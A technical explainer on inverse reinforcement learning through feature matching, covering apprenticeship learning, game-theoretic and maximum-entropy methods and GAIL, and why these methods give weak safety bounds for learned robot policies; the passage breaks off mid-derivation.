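# Feature-count-based inverse reinforcement learning and its weaknesses for safety bounds

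## What are feature counts, and what should a safety bound say?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an expert's goals from a record of the expert's behaviour. An algorithm looks for a reward, a numerical score for each situation, under which the expert's actions make sense. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

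Ordinary reinforcement learning needs someone to write the reward down first, and for many tasks nobody can. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its example. A driver weighs following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could both drive, but neither believed he could state how much weight each factor should get. Engineers in that position tend to adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, but it is easier to show the machine how to drive.

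Abbeel and Ng described every situation by a list of known features and compared the learner with the expert by their feature counts, the total amount of each feature they accumulate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a current textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), still introduces the subject this way. Feature counts also suggest a safety check, because if the learner's counts are close to the expert's, its performance cannot be far from the expert's. It is harder to say how useful this check is when the expert has given only a few demonstrations, and the answer depends on some definitions.

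### States, policies and values

The standard model of a task that unfolds step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (for example, a car's position and surroundings), a set of actions, and a table of probabilities for the next state given the present state and the chosen action. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function R that assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

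A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its size, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The value of a policy, V(π), is the total discounted reward it collects, averaged over the randomness in the starting state, the actions and the transitions.

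Reinforcement learning starts from the complete MDP and searches for the policy with the highest value. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an MDP without the reward, usually written MDP\R, and a set of demonstrations. A demonstration is one recorded trajectory of the expert's states, usually with the actions.

A robot could copy the expert's action in each state without learning a reward. Gammelli and colleagues explain the drawback with a robot that must cross a city quickly. If it has learned only to turn right at a certain junction, that doesn't help it choose a turn at a junction the expert never visited. But it can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration if it has learned that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs.

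Papers differ on how good the expert has to be. Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour, and two of their three algorithms take the expert's whole policy as known. Only the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which is all that a robot will have in practice. Abbeel and Ng assumed only that the expert tries to maximise the reward, and may fail. The difference matters for safety bounds because a bound on the robot's performance has to be stated relative to some standard.

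### From features to value

A feature is a number between 0 and 1 that describes one aspect of a state, such as whether the car has just hit another car or whether it is in the middle lane. With k features, each state s has a feature vector φ(s) of length k. The linear assumption says that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The designer supplies the features, and the weights w are unknown. Substituting this reward into the definition of value gives

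V(π) = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)] = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π)

where E denotes the average over trajectories that follow π, and the sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The third step is the one that matters. The weights are the same in every state and at every time, so they come out of the sum and out of the average. What remains, μ(π), is a list of k numbers: the expected discounted total of each feature under π. These are the feature expectations, or expected feature counts.

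A small delivery robot, for example, crosses two kinds of ground, road and gravel, with one feature for each and γ = 0.9. Its short route passes over two road cells and then one gravel cell, where the trip ends. The road count is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the gravel count is 0.9² = 0.81. If the weights are (−0.2, −0.8), which penalize gravel four times as much as road, the value of the route is −0.2 × 1.9 − 0.8 × 0.81 = −1.028. The robot could also take a detour of five road cells with no gravel. The table gives the detour's counts and the value of both routes under these weights and under a second set that penalizes gravel only 1.5 times as much as road.

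| Route | Feature counts (road, gravel) | Value with weights (−0.2, −0.8) | Value with weights (−0.4, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, over gravel | (1.9, 0.81) | −1.028 | −1.246 |
| Detour, all road | (4.095, 0) | −0.819 | −1.638 |

The counts in the first column do not depend on the weights, so anyone who knows the map and the policy can compute them without knowing what the expert wants. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every set of weights. Feature matching (finding a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's) can therefore succeed without finding the right reward.

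The expert's own feature expectations cannot be computed directly, because the expert's policy is unknown. Abbeel and Ng estimate them with empirical feature counts, which are the discounted feature totals of each demonstration, averaged over the demonstrations. If the expert takes the short route once and the detour once, the empirical counts are about (3.0, 0.41), but an average over two trips could easily be far from the expert's true feature expectations. Cutting off long trajectories adds a smaller error that the designer can control. With γ = 0.9, stopping after 44 steps changes each count by less than 0.1.

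Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a feature may be any non-linear function of the state, so assuming the reward is linear in the features does not limit which rewards the model can express. The designer must therefore choose features that can express the true reward. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward contains a part that the features cannot reproduce, the extra shortfall of their method grows at most in proportion to the largest value of that part. This guarantee helps little when the designer has left out something large.

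### Policy loss, and the scale of the weights

Brown and Niekum measure how bad a policy is by its policy loss, which they call expected value difference. It is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the policy under evaluation, both under the expert's true reward:

loss(π_eval) = V(π*) − V(π_eval)

Here π* is the best policy and π_eval is the evaluation policy, whose loss we want to bound. The evaluation policy may come from the demonstrations, but an engineer could also have tuned it by hand, or a robot could have learned it on another task.

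Abbeel and Ng's guarantee concerns a different quantity, the gap between the learned policy and the expert. The two are easy to connect:

V(π*) − V(π_eval) = [V(π*) − V(π_expert)] + [V(π_expert) − V(π_eval)]

The first bracket is the expert's own shortfall. The second is the loss relative to the expert, and comparing feature counts can give some information about it. Suppose the true weights are (−0.2, −0.8) and the expert, misjudging the gravel, always takes the short route. A robot that imitates the expert exactly has the same feature counts and zero loss relative to the expert, but its policy loss is 0.209 because the detour was better. The two measures are equal only when the expert is optimal, so a safety claim that doesn't specify which one it refers to may leave out the effect of the expert's mistakes. The second bracket is negative when the robot does better than the expert, as it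 would here by taking the detour.

The weights need a fixed scale before either quantity can be bounded. Multiplying (−0.2, −0.8) by 100 leaves every comparison between routes unchanged, so the expert behaves identically, but the loss of the short route rises from 0.209 to 20.9. Dividing by 100 shrinks it to 0.002. Behaviour alone cannot determine the scale, and without a convention the loss could be any positive number. Brown and Niekum therefore require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, as they do in both columns of the table. Any reward can be rescaled to fit except the all-zero one, under which every policy is equally good.

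Abbeel and Ng limit the sum of the weights' absolute values to at most 1. Gammelli and colleagues instead limit the 2-norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, to at most 1. This limit is looser because it allows a reward as large as √k when k features are all fully present in one state. Loss figures computed under the two limits are therefore not directly comparable.

Fixing the scale means the loss no longer has a natural unit. A loss of 0.2 is a fraction of a reward range that the designer has set to 1, and somebody still has to work out what it means in bruises or minutes. Fixing the scale also doesn't settle which reward is right, since infinitely many normalised rewards can fit the same behaviour.

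### What a safety bound has to do

Brown and Niekum give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. The robot may have learned the task well, but the hospital cannot tell, because it has only the demonstrations and no formula for scoring a lift. The decision to deploy the robot depends on how much anyone can prove about its policy, which is a separate question from how well the policy performs.

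A safety bound, the answer to that second question, is an upper limit on the policy loss, stated with a confidence level. It is computed from the MDP\R, the evaluation policy and the demonstrations, without knowing the true reward. If the limit is low enough, the hospital can let the robot lift patients. If it is too high, Brown and Niekum suggest that the robot request more demonstrations until the limit falls within an allowed margin.

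A point estimate cannot supply such a limit, because it is a single best guess with no statement of how wrong it may be. Suppose an algorithm infers the weights (−0.2, −0.8) from the delivery expert's behavior. The robot takes the detour, which has zero loss under those weights, but the estimate does not indicate that other weights might be true.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) showed how to combine prior knowledge with evidence from the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions, called the posterior. Suppose the posterior puts 70% on the weights (−0.2, −0.8) and 30% on (−0.4, −0.6). The best guess is still (−0.2, −0.8), and the detour loses nothing if that guess is right. But under the second set of weights the short route is better by 0.392, so there is a 30% chance of a loss of that size. An upper limit on the loss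 that holds with 95% probability must therefore be at least 0.392.

The percentage attached to a bound can mean different things. In Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the probability covers random variation in the trajectories the expert produces. In a posterior, it covers uncertainty about which reward is the true one. A reader who sees "95%" on a certificate needs to know which is meant.

Wherever the percentage comes from, we can test whether the bound holds as often as it should. Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so calibrated 95% bounds hold in about 95% of cases. A hospital cannot run this test on its own robot, because the test requires knowing the true reward. Brown and Niekum run it in simulation. They generate 200 random grid worlds, each with a reward that they know and the algorithm does not, and compute a bound in each. They define accuracy as the fraction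 of worlds in which the bound lies above the true loss. Accuracy above 95% means the bounds are overcautious. Accuracy well below it, such as 70%, is worse for safety because the true loss exceeds the bound dangerously often.

A bound can be accurate without being useful, since a huge number is always a valid upper limit. With features between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, each feature count lies between 0 and 10, so the counts of two policies differ by at most 10 on any feature. With normalised weights, the loss cannot exceed 10 either. A bound of 10 or more is vacuous because it holds for every policy, including one that drops the patient. Brown and Niekum therefore also measure bound error, the bound minus the true loss, and want it to be small. A negative error means the bound has failed. Failures lower the average error, so an average near zero is a good result only if accuracy is also high.

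They require a tight bound to be tighter than a simpler limit computed from feature counts alone. This is a modest standard, because a bound can be tighter than a very loose one and still be useless on a ward. A more demanding test is to compare the bound with the loss the hospital is prepared to accept.

Brown and Niekum's last criterion is that a bound should be both accurate and tight when there are few demonstrations. With unlimited demonstrations, the empirical feature counts converge to the expert's true ones, and much of the difficulty goes away. But every demonstration of a lift requires a nurse's time and a person to lift, and if a bound becomes informative only after thousands of demonstrations, it is too late to use it in deciding whether to deploy.

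## How does feature matching learn from demonstrations?

Abbeel and Ng prove in three lines that feature matching is enough to perform about as well as the expert. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that those of some policy π lie within a straight-line distance ε of them, so that ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε. Then for any weights w whose absolute values sum to at most 1:

|V(π) − V(π_expert)| = |w·μ(π) − w·μ_E|

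= |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)|

≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1·ε = ε

The first line is the formula for value under the linear assumption. The third uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths) and the fact that the length of w never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The result doesn't depend on the true weights, so it holds whatever the expert wants, as long as the features can express it.

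The inequality holds in both directions, so a policy that matches the expert is at most ε better or worse than the expert. The algorithms below treat μ_E as known, although a robot has only the empirical counts.

### Closing the distance

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needs a reinforcement learning routine that finds the best policy for any given reward. The max-margin version works as follows.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
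2. Find the weights, with length ‖w‖₂ at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Find the best policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the list with its feature expectations, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse part. If the policies found so far are π₀, π₁ and so on, it computes

t = max over w of [ min over j of w·(μ_E − μ(π_j)) ]

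A wide margin means that, under some reward, the expert does much better than every policy on the list. Step 4 adds the policy that does best under that reward, so the expert can no longer beat the whole list by as much under it. Abbeel and Ng point out that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, solves the same problem when it separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. The expert's feature expectations form one group, and those of the learned policies form the other. Step 2 therefore needs a quadratic programming solver.

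The projection version does not need the solver. It tracks one point, μ̄, which starts at the feature expectations of the first policy. In each round it sets the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄, the vector from μ̄ to the expert's feature expectations, μ_E. If the vector's length is at most ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it finds the best policy for those weights and moves μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line through μ̄ and that policy's feature expectations.

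An example with two features can illustrate feature matching. The expert has feature expectations (2, 1), the starting policy has (0, 0), and the other available policies have (3, 0) and (1, 2).

| Round | Current point μ̄ | Weights w | Distance to expert | Best policy under w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 2.24 | (3, 0), with value 6 against 4 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 2), with value 2 against 0 |
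| 3 | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.45 | (3, 0), with value 1.2 against 0.8 |

In round 1 the expert has more of both features than the starting policy, so both get positive weight and the policy at (3, 0) scores highest. The nearest point to the expert's (2, 1) on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 0) is (2, 0). That point matches the expert on the first feature but has none of the second, so in round 2 all the weight goes to the second feature and the policy at (1, 2) scores highest. The nearest point to the expert on the line from (2, 0) to (1, 2) is (1.6, 0.8), which is within ε = 0.5 of the expert, so the algorithm stops. The weights served as search directions, and Abbeel and Ng do not claim that any of them are the expert's.

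### What the algorithm returns

No single policy in the example has feature expectations (1.6, 0.8), so the robot has to mix policies to reach that point. Before each trip, it picks one policy at random and follows it to the end. Because feature expectations are averages, the mixture's feature expectations are the average of its members', weighted by how often the robot picks each one. The robot uses the starting policy on 20% of trips and the other two on 40% each, which gives 0.4 × (3, 0) + 0.4 × (1, 2) = (1.6, 0.8).

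The learner's feature counts match the expert's on average over many trips, so no single trip has to resemble the expert's. A driver who always keeps a moderate distance can have the same feature expectations as one who drives timidly on some trips and tailgates on others. The two are equally good if the reward is linear in the features, but not if the designer has left out a feature that penalizes tailgating.

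Abbeel and Ng alternatively let a person inspect the algorithm's list of policies and pick an acceptable one. When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list is no more than ε worse than the expert under the true reward, but which one depends on the unknown weights. If only the first feature matters, the policy with feature counts (3, 0) beats the expert, and if only the second matters, the policy with (1, 2) does. Some list of at most k + 1 policies is always enough, where k is the number of features, so the person's task stays manageable.

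The current textbook version, printed by Gammelli and colleagues, is simpler. When the margin is small enough, the algorithm returns the single policy on the list that best matches the expert. The three-line proof does not cover this shortcut. In the example, the policies at (3, 0) and (1, 2) are both 1.41 from the expert, although a mixture of the two matches the expert exactly. Whichever one the robot adopts, it is worse than the expert by 1 under some allowed weights. For (1, 2), the weights (0.5, −0.5) give the expert a value of 0.5 and the policy a value of −0.5. An engineer who follows the textbook should check the returned policy's distance from the expert before quoting ε.

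### How many rounds it takes

Each round makes progress because of how the algorithm chooses the new policy. It is the best policy for the weights μ_E − μ̄, so it reaches at least as far in the expert's direction as the expert does. The line from μ̄ towards it must then pass closer to the expert than μ̄ is. If d is the current distance and D = √k/(1 − γ) is the greatest possible distance between two points, the squared distance shrinks in each round by a factor of D²/(D² + d²) or better. Repeating this until the distance is below ε gives Abbeel and Ng's bound, which holds for both versions. The number of rounds is at most of the order of

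k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

The bound guarantees that the algorithm stops, but it is very loose. With two features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, Abbeel and Ng's proof allows about 5,400 rounds. The example needed only two new policies, and their driving simulations ran for 30 rounds. The published proof also assumes that some mixture of policies can match the expert's counts exactly, which may not hold when those counts are averaged from a few demonstrations. For that case, they refer to a longer proof that the algorithm's counts converge to within a small distance of the estimate.

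The shrinking factor approaches 1 as d gets small, so progress can be slow near the end. If the example continues past round 3, the projection version alternates between (3, 0) and (1, 2), and the distance falls only to 0.37 and then 0.33. An equal mixture of the two gives a perfect match at (2, 1). The max-margin version finds this mixture in round 3 because it considers every mixture of the policies on its list.

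*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) explains the slow finish by showing that the projection version is equivalent to the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. This is a general method for minimizing a function over a region with flat sides, here the set of all achievable feature expectations. Optimization theory offers a remedy called "away steps", which also move the current point away from earlier choices that now slow its progress, such as the starting policy in the example. With away steps, the distance falls by a constant factor per round, which is much faster.

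In Abbeel and Ng's grid world experiment, the max-margin and projection versions converged at similar speeds, with projection slightly faster. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) says the max-margin version has a better theoretical convergence rate, but wrongly adds that Abbeel and Ng observed this advantage in practice.

### Playing against the worst weights

A robot that matches a bad expert will be about as bad as the expert. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, set out to remove this ceiling. They treat learning as a game with two players. The apprentice chooses a policy, possibly a mixed one, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst relative to the expert. The apprentice's best result in this game is

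v = max over policies π of [ min over w of (w·μ(π) − w·μ_E) ]

The opponent may use only weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, so the designer has to know for each feature whether more of it is good, and flip the sign of any feature where more is bad. The designer doesn't need to know how much each feature matters.

The value v is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v is the same if the opponent commits to the weights first. The apprentice can then play the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert's.

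Suppose the expert in the earlier example were at (1, 1) instead of (2, 1), with the same three policies available. Feature matching would try to match (1, 1). The game instead produces a mixture that uses the policy at (3, 0) on a quarter of the trips and the policy at (1, 2) on the rest. Its feature expectations are (1.5, 1.5), so it beats the expert by 0.5 under every set of weights the opponent may choose, and v = 0.5. The map, the features and the expert's counts are enough to prove this improvement without knowing the true weights. For the original expert at (2, 1), v is 0, since any gain on one feature would mean an equal loss on the other.

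This game has too many policies to write out in full, so Syed and Schapire adapt an existing method that updates the weights by multiplication. The algorithm starts with equal weight on every feature and repeats the following steps for T rounds.

1. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
2. Find the best policy for those weights and compute its feature expectations.
3. Compare these with the expert's, feature by feature, on a scale from 0 (far below the expert) to 1 (far above).
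4. Multiply each weight by β raised to the power of that feature's score, where β is a fixed number below 1.

Features on which the policy scores higher than the expert lose weight relative to those on which it scores lower. The next policy therefore has to do better on the features where this one fell short. At the end, the robot mixes all T policies with equal probability.

The guarantee is now only a lower bound. With high probability, given enough rounds and demonstrations, V(π) ≥ V(π_expert) + v − ε. The number of rounds grows with ln k, where k is the number of features, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k. Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the number of rounds by 3 and Abbeel and Ng's bound by 300.

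Any improvement over the expert comes from knowing the signs of the weights. A designer who is unsure of a sign can include both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire show that doing this for every feature forces v to 0 and returns the algorithm to imitation, because any excess over the expert on a feature is a shortfall on its negative, and the opponent will put its weight on the negative. A wrong sign is worse than an unknown one. If the second feature in the modified example were harmful, with true weights (0, −1), the mixture at (1.5, 1.5) would be worse than the expert by 0.5.

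Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with the projection version in a simulation of a car on a three-lane highway. They used three features, speed, collision avoidance and staying on the road, each defined so that higher values were better. One demonstrator drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. A second drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. They also ran their algorithm without a demonstrator by setting the expert's feature counts to zero.

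| Demonstrator | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Game version | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Game version | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Game version | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection version copied the bad driver's 2.23 collisions a second, as expected from its two-sided guarantee, while the game version had none. This comparison favors the game version only if collisions are bad. Abbeel and Ng's own simulations included a "nasty" style whose aim was to hit as many cars as possible, and for a demonstrator who really wants that, only the projection version gives the right answer.

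With the fast demonstrator, the game version still hit a car every two seconds, although it had no collisions without a demonstrator. This happens because the guarantee requires the apprentice to do about as well as the expert even if speed is all that matters, so a demonstrator at top speed leaves it no room to slow down. Requiring the apprentice to do no worse than the expert under any weights can therefore be more dangerous than giving it no expert at all.

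### Choosing among the policies that match

Many policies can have the same feature expectations, and the methods described so far have no principle for choosing among them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) chooses the probability distribution over trajectories that has the greatest entropy among those whose expected feature counts match the expert's. Entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the trajectories ζ. Maximizing it makes one trajectory more probable than another only as far as matching the counts requires.

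The form of the answer follows from calculus. Attach a multiplier to each count that has to match, collect the multipliers in a vector w, and set the derivative to zero. The result is log P(ζ) = w·f(ζ) + constant, where f(ζ) is the list of feature counts along the trajectory. In other words,

P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of the exponentials over all trajectories. The multipliers act as reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward have equal probability, and a better trajectory is exponentially more likely.

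To find w, Ziebart and colleagues maximize the probability of the demonstrations, and the slope of its logarithm has a simple form. For one demonstration the logarithm is w·f(ζ) − log Z(w), and the derivative of log Z(w) is the model's own expected feature count. Averaged over the demonstrations, the slope is

gradient = empirical feature counts − learner's expected feature counts

If the expert in the delivery robot example takes the detour on three trips out of four, the expert's counts for road and gravel are (3.546, 0.203). Suppose the algorithm starts from the weights (−0.2, −0.8). The detour is then better by 0.209, so the model takes it with probability 55% and has expected counts of (3.112, 0.363). The gradient is (0.434, −0.160). A step in that direction raises the weight on road and lowers the weight on gravel, which makes the detour more likely. The steps end when the model takes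 the detour 75% of the time. The counts then match, and Abbeel and Ng's three-line proof applies as before.

Multiplying all the weights by 100 doesn't change the ranking of routes, but it makes this model predict the detour practically every time. Larger weights therefore describe a more consistent expert.

The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so a program cannot list them all. Ziebart and colleagues compute the learner's expected feature counts in two passes over the states. The backward pass starts from the end of the trajectory and adds up, for each state and action, the exponentiated rewards of every way to continue. Dividing an action's total by its state's total gives the probability of that action. The forward pass starts from the first state and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's visits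 by its features and summing over the states gives the expected feature counts.

All of this is exact when actions have deterministic outcomes. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the formula by the transition probabilities and call the result an approximation, which assumes that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Gammelli and colleagues give the same formula without that caveat.

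The maximum-entropy model also differs from models that score one action at a time, such as Ramachandran and Amir's. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. An action-by-action model gives one half to the route with its own first turn and one quarter to each of the others, only because of where the junctions are.

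Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each road segment and turn with 22 features, trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403. They compared the method with several others, including maximum margin planning, which looks for weights that make the expert outscore every other policy by a margin that grows with how much the policy differs from the expert. It allows exceptions but penalizes them.

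| Method | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the route right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-by-action model (lowest-cost route) | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The lead over the action-by-action model is about one percentage point in distance, a difference reported as statistically significant. The test measures how well the model predicts drivers. It does not measure policy loss, because the drivers' true reward was unknown.

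### How current texts present the method

Gammelli and colleagues teach apprenticeship learning, maximum margin planning and maximum entropy as three answers to the problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour. They introduce the maximum-entropy method as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but their equations, like those of Ziebart and colleagues, give a distribution over trajectories and a single fitted weight vector. This matters for safety because a distribution over rewards would measure uncertainty about the reward, which a distribution over trajectories does not.

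The method singles out one distribution over trajectories, but several sets of weights can produce that distribution when features overlap. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) makes a similar mistake in its background section when it states that the method can "uniquely recover the optimal cost".

Exact matching can fail when demonstrations are few. If the delivery expert takes the detour every time, the model must take it with probability 1, which no finite weights achieve, so the algorithm keeps increasing the weights without end. In *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2026; first presented at a conference in 2015) describe this problem and prevent it by capping the size of each weight. They note that a low cap keeps the policy close to random. A designer can therefore use the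 cap to express how far to trust the demonstrations, but the method does not check whether that choice is right.

One method adds trajectories of unknown quality, such as recordings of other drivers, and penalizes weights that give very different rewards to similar trajectories. In a simulated highway task with one expert demonstration and 20 extra trajectories, this method beat plain maximum entropy when at least 15% of the extra trajectories came from expert-like behaviour, but did worse when none came from such behaviour.

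### Matching features that the algorithm learns

Every method so far depends on a list of features that a designer wrote down. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), by Ho and Ermon, shows how to relax this. They start from a general form of apprenticeship learning, which picks the policy that minimizes the expert's largest lead over a whole class of rewards:

min over π of [ max over R in the class of (V_R(π_expert) − V_R(π)) ]

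Here V_R is the value under the reward R. If the class consists of linear rewards with weight vectors of length at most 1, the expert's largest lead equals ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂, the distance that Abbeel and Ng reduce. If the weights are instead non-negative and sum to 1, the formula is Syed and Schapire's game. Ho and Ermon warn that with a narrow class, the learner generally does not behave like the expert unless the designer has chosen the features very carefully.

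The widest class of rewards contains every function of state and action, which amounts to having a separate feature for each state-action pair. The feature expectations then become the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every reward in this class. But a few demonstrations leave most pairs unvisited, and a large task has too many pairs to tabulate.

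Ho and Ermon therefore train a classifier D alongside the policy. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) writes out its objective:

max over D of ( E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] )

The classifier learns to give high scores to the expert's state-action pairs and low scores to the learner's, while the policy learns to produce pairs that the classifier cannot distinguish from the expert's. When the two occupancy measures are equal, the classifier's optimal output is one half everywhere. The classifier plays the role of Syed and Schapire's opponent, since it is trained to detect whatever difference between expert and learner is easiest to detect. If it is a neural network, its hidden layers compute features of the state and action, and training adjusts these features to expose the remaining differences.

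*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) states the method in its now usual form. The policy gets a bonus for entropy and minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its own occupancy measure and the expert's, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the practical reasons for the change, which are that the method scales to large tasks and does not limit the reward to combinations of a few fixed features.

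If the features are learned, the designer no longer has to guess the right ones, but it becomes harder to prove anything about the result. With ten fixed features, the three-line proof requires the learner's ten feature averages to be close to the expert's. An equally general guarantee for learned features requires the learner's and expert's occupancy measures to be close over all states and actions, most of which appear in no demonstration.

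## Why does it give one reward and no measure of doubt?

Inferring a reward from demonstrations involves two kinds of uncertainty. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so even unlimited demonstrations would not single one out. A small set of demonstrations also gives only a rough picture of the behaviour itself. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons why a point estimate of the reward can be a problem. It adds that applications of inverse reinforcement learning to real roads and robots generally learn only a point estimate. Feature matching does too, and its output reflects neither kind of uncertainty.

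### What the algorithm does with the counts

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm takes a vector of feature counts as input and never uses the number of demonstrations behind it. Suppose the delivery expert can take a detour of 5 road cells or a short route of 2 road cells and 1 gravel cell, and takes the detour on three trips in four. Without discounting, the expert's true counts for road and gravel are (4.25, 0.25). If the robot sees only four trips, there is a 32% chance that all four are detours. The empirical counts are then (5, 0), the robot always takes the detour, and the algorithm computes a distance of zero, although the distance to the expert's true counts is 0.79.

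The result would still be zero with four thousand recorded detours. Abbeel and Ng address sampling error in a separate theorem about how many demonstrations are enough, but the algorithm doesn't compute an error for the demonstrations it is given.

The weights are also not an estimate of the reward. Suppose the expert always takes the detour and the projection version starts from the short route. Its first weights are the expert's counts minus the short route's, (5, 0) − (2, 1) = (3, −1). The detour is the best route under these weights and matches the expert exactly. The difference that would supply the next weights is then (0, 0), so the algorithm stops.

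Neither vector describes what the expert wants. The first rewards the robot for every road cell, so a robot that planned with it would drive in circles wherever the map allowed. The second makes every route equally good. In the projection version, the last difference is never longer than the tolerance ε, so a closer match leaves a weight vector closer to zero. Abbeel and Ng write that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly", and that their guarantees do not depend on recovering it.

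### One detour, many rewards

To set sampling error aside, suppose the expert is optimal and the robot has watched an unlimited number of trips, all of them detours. Let a road cell cost r and a gravel cell cost g, with r + g = 1. The detour costs 5r and the short route costs 2r + g. The detour is at least as good when 5r ≤ 2r + g, which simplifies to g ≥ 3r. Since r + g = 1, this means g ≥ 0.75. Every gravel cost from 0.75 to 1 therefore fits the demonstrations, and more trips from the same start cannot narrow the range.

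Now the robot has to deliver from a new start. The crossing is still 2 road cells and 1 gravel cell, but the detour is 10 road cells. The advantage of crossing is

10r − (2r + g) = 8r − g = 8 − 9g

Crossing is better by 1.25 if g = 0.75 and worse by 1 if g = 1. The two options are equal at about g = 0.89, which is well inside the range of values that fit the demonstrations. So although the robot matches the demonstrated feature counts exactly, the demonstrations don't determine the right action from the new start.

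This does not contradict Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. Feature expectations are averages computed for one distribution of starting states and one table of transition probabilities, and the guarantee covers only that distribution and that table.

A designer can add a rule that picks one reward from the range. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper linking the subject to related work in economics, describes maximum margin as the rule Ng and Russell used to select a unique set of weights. In the example, the detour's lead over the short route is 4g − 3, which is largest at g = 1. The rule therefore selects a reward that puts the whole penalty on gravel and none on road. A robot that planned with this reward would drive a thousand road cells to avoid one cell of gravel, which no demonstration supports.

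The problem is not limited to examples with two kinds of ground. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what infinitely many trajectories from an optimal expert reveal about the reward. In states the expert never visits, the reward is effectively unconstrained, as long as entering those states doesn't become attractive enough to make the expert's own choices wrong. Assuming a few shared features restricts this freedom, because every road cell must then have the same reward. That restriction was not enough to identify the reward in the detour example.

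### Why maximum entropy does not settle it

The entropy rule of Ziebart and colleagues removes one form of ambiguity by selecting a single distribution over trajectories, but it does not necessarily select a single reward.

Return to the expert who takes the detour on 75% of trips, and suppose there are enough trips to know this exactly. In the maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of the odds between two routes equals the difference in their rewards. The odds are 3 to 1, so the costs have to satisfy

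g − 3r = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

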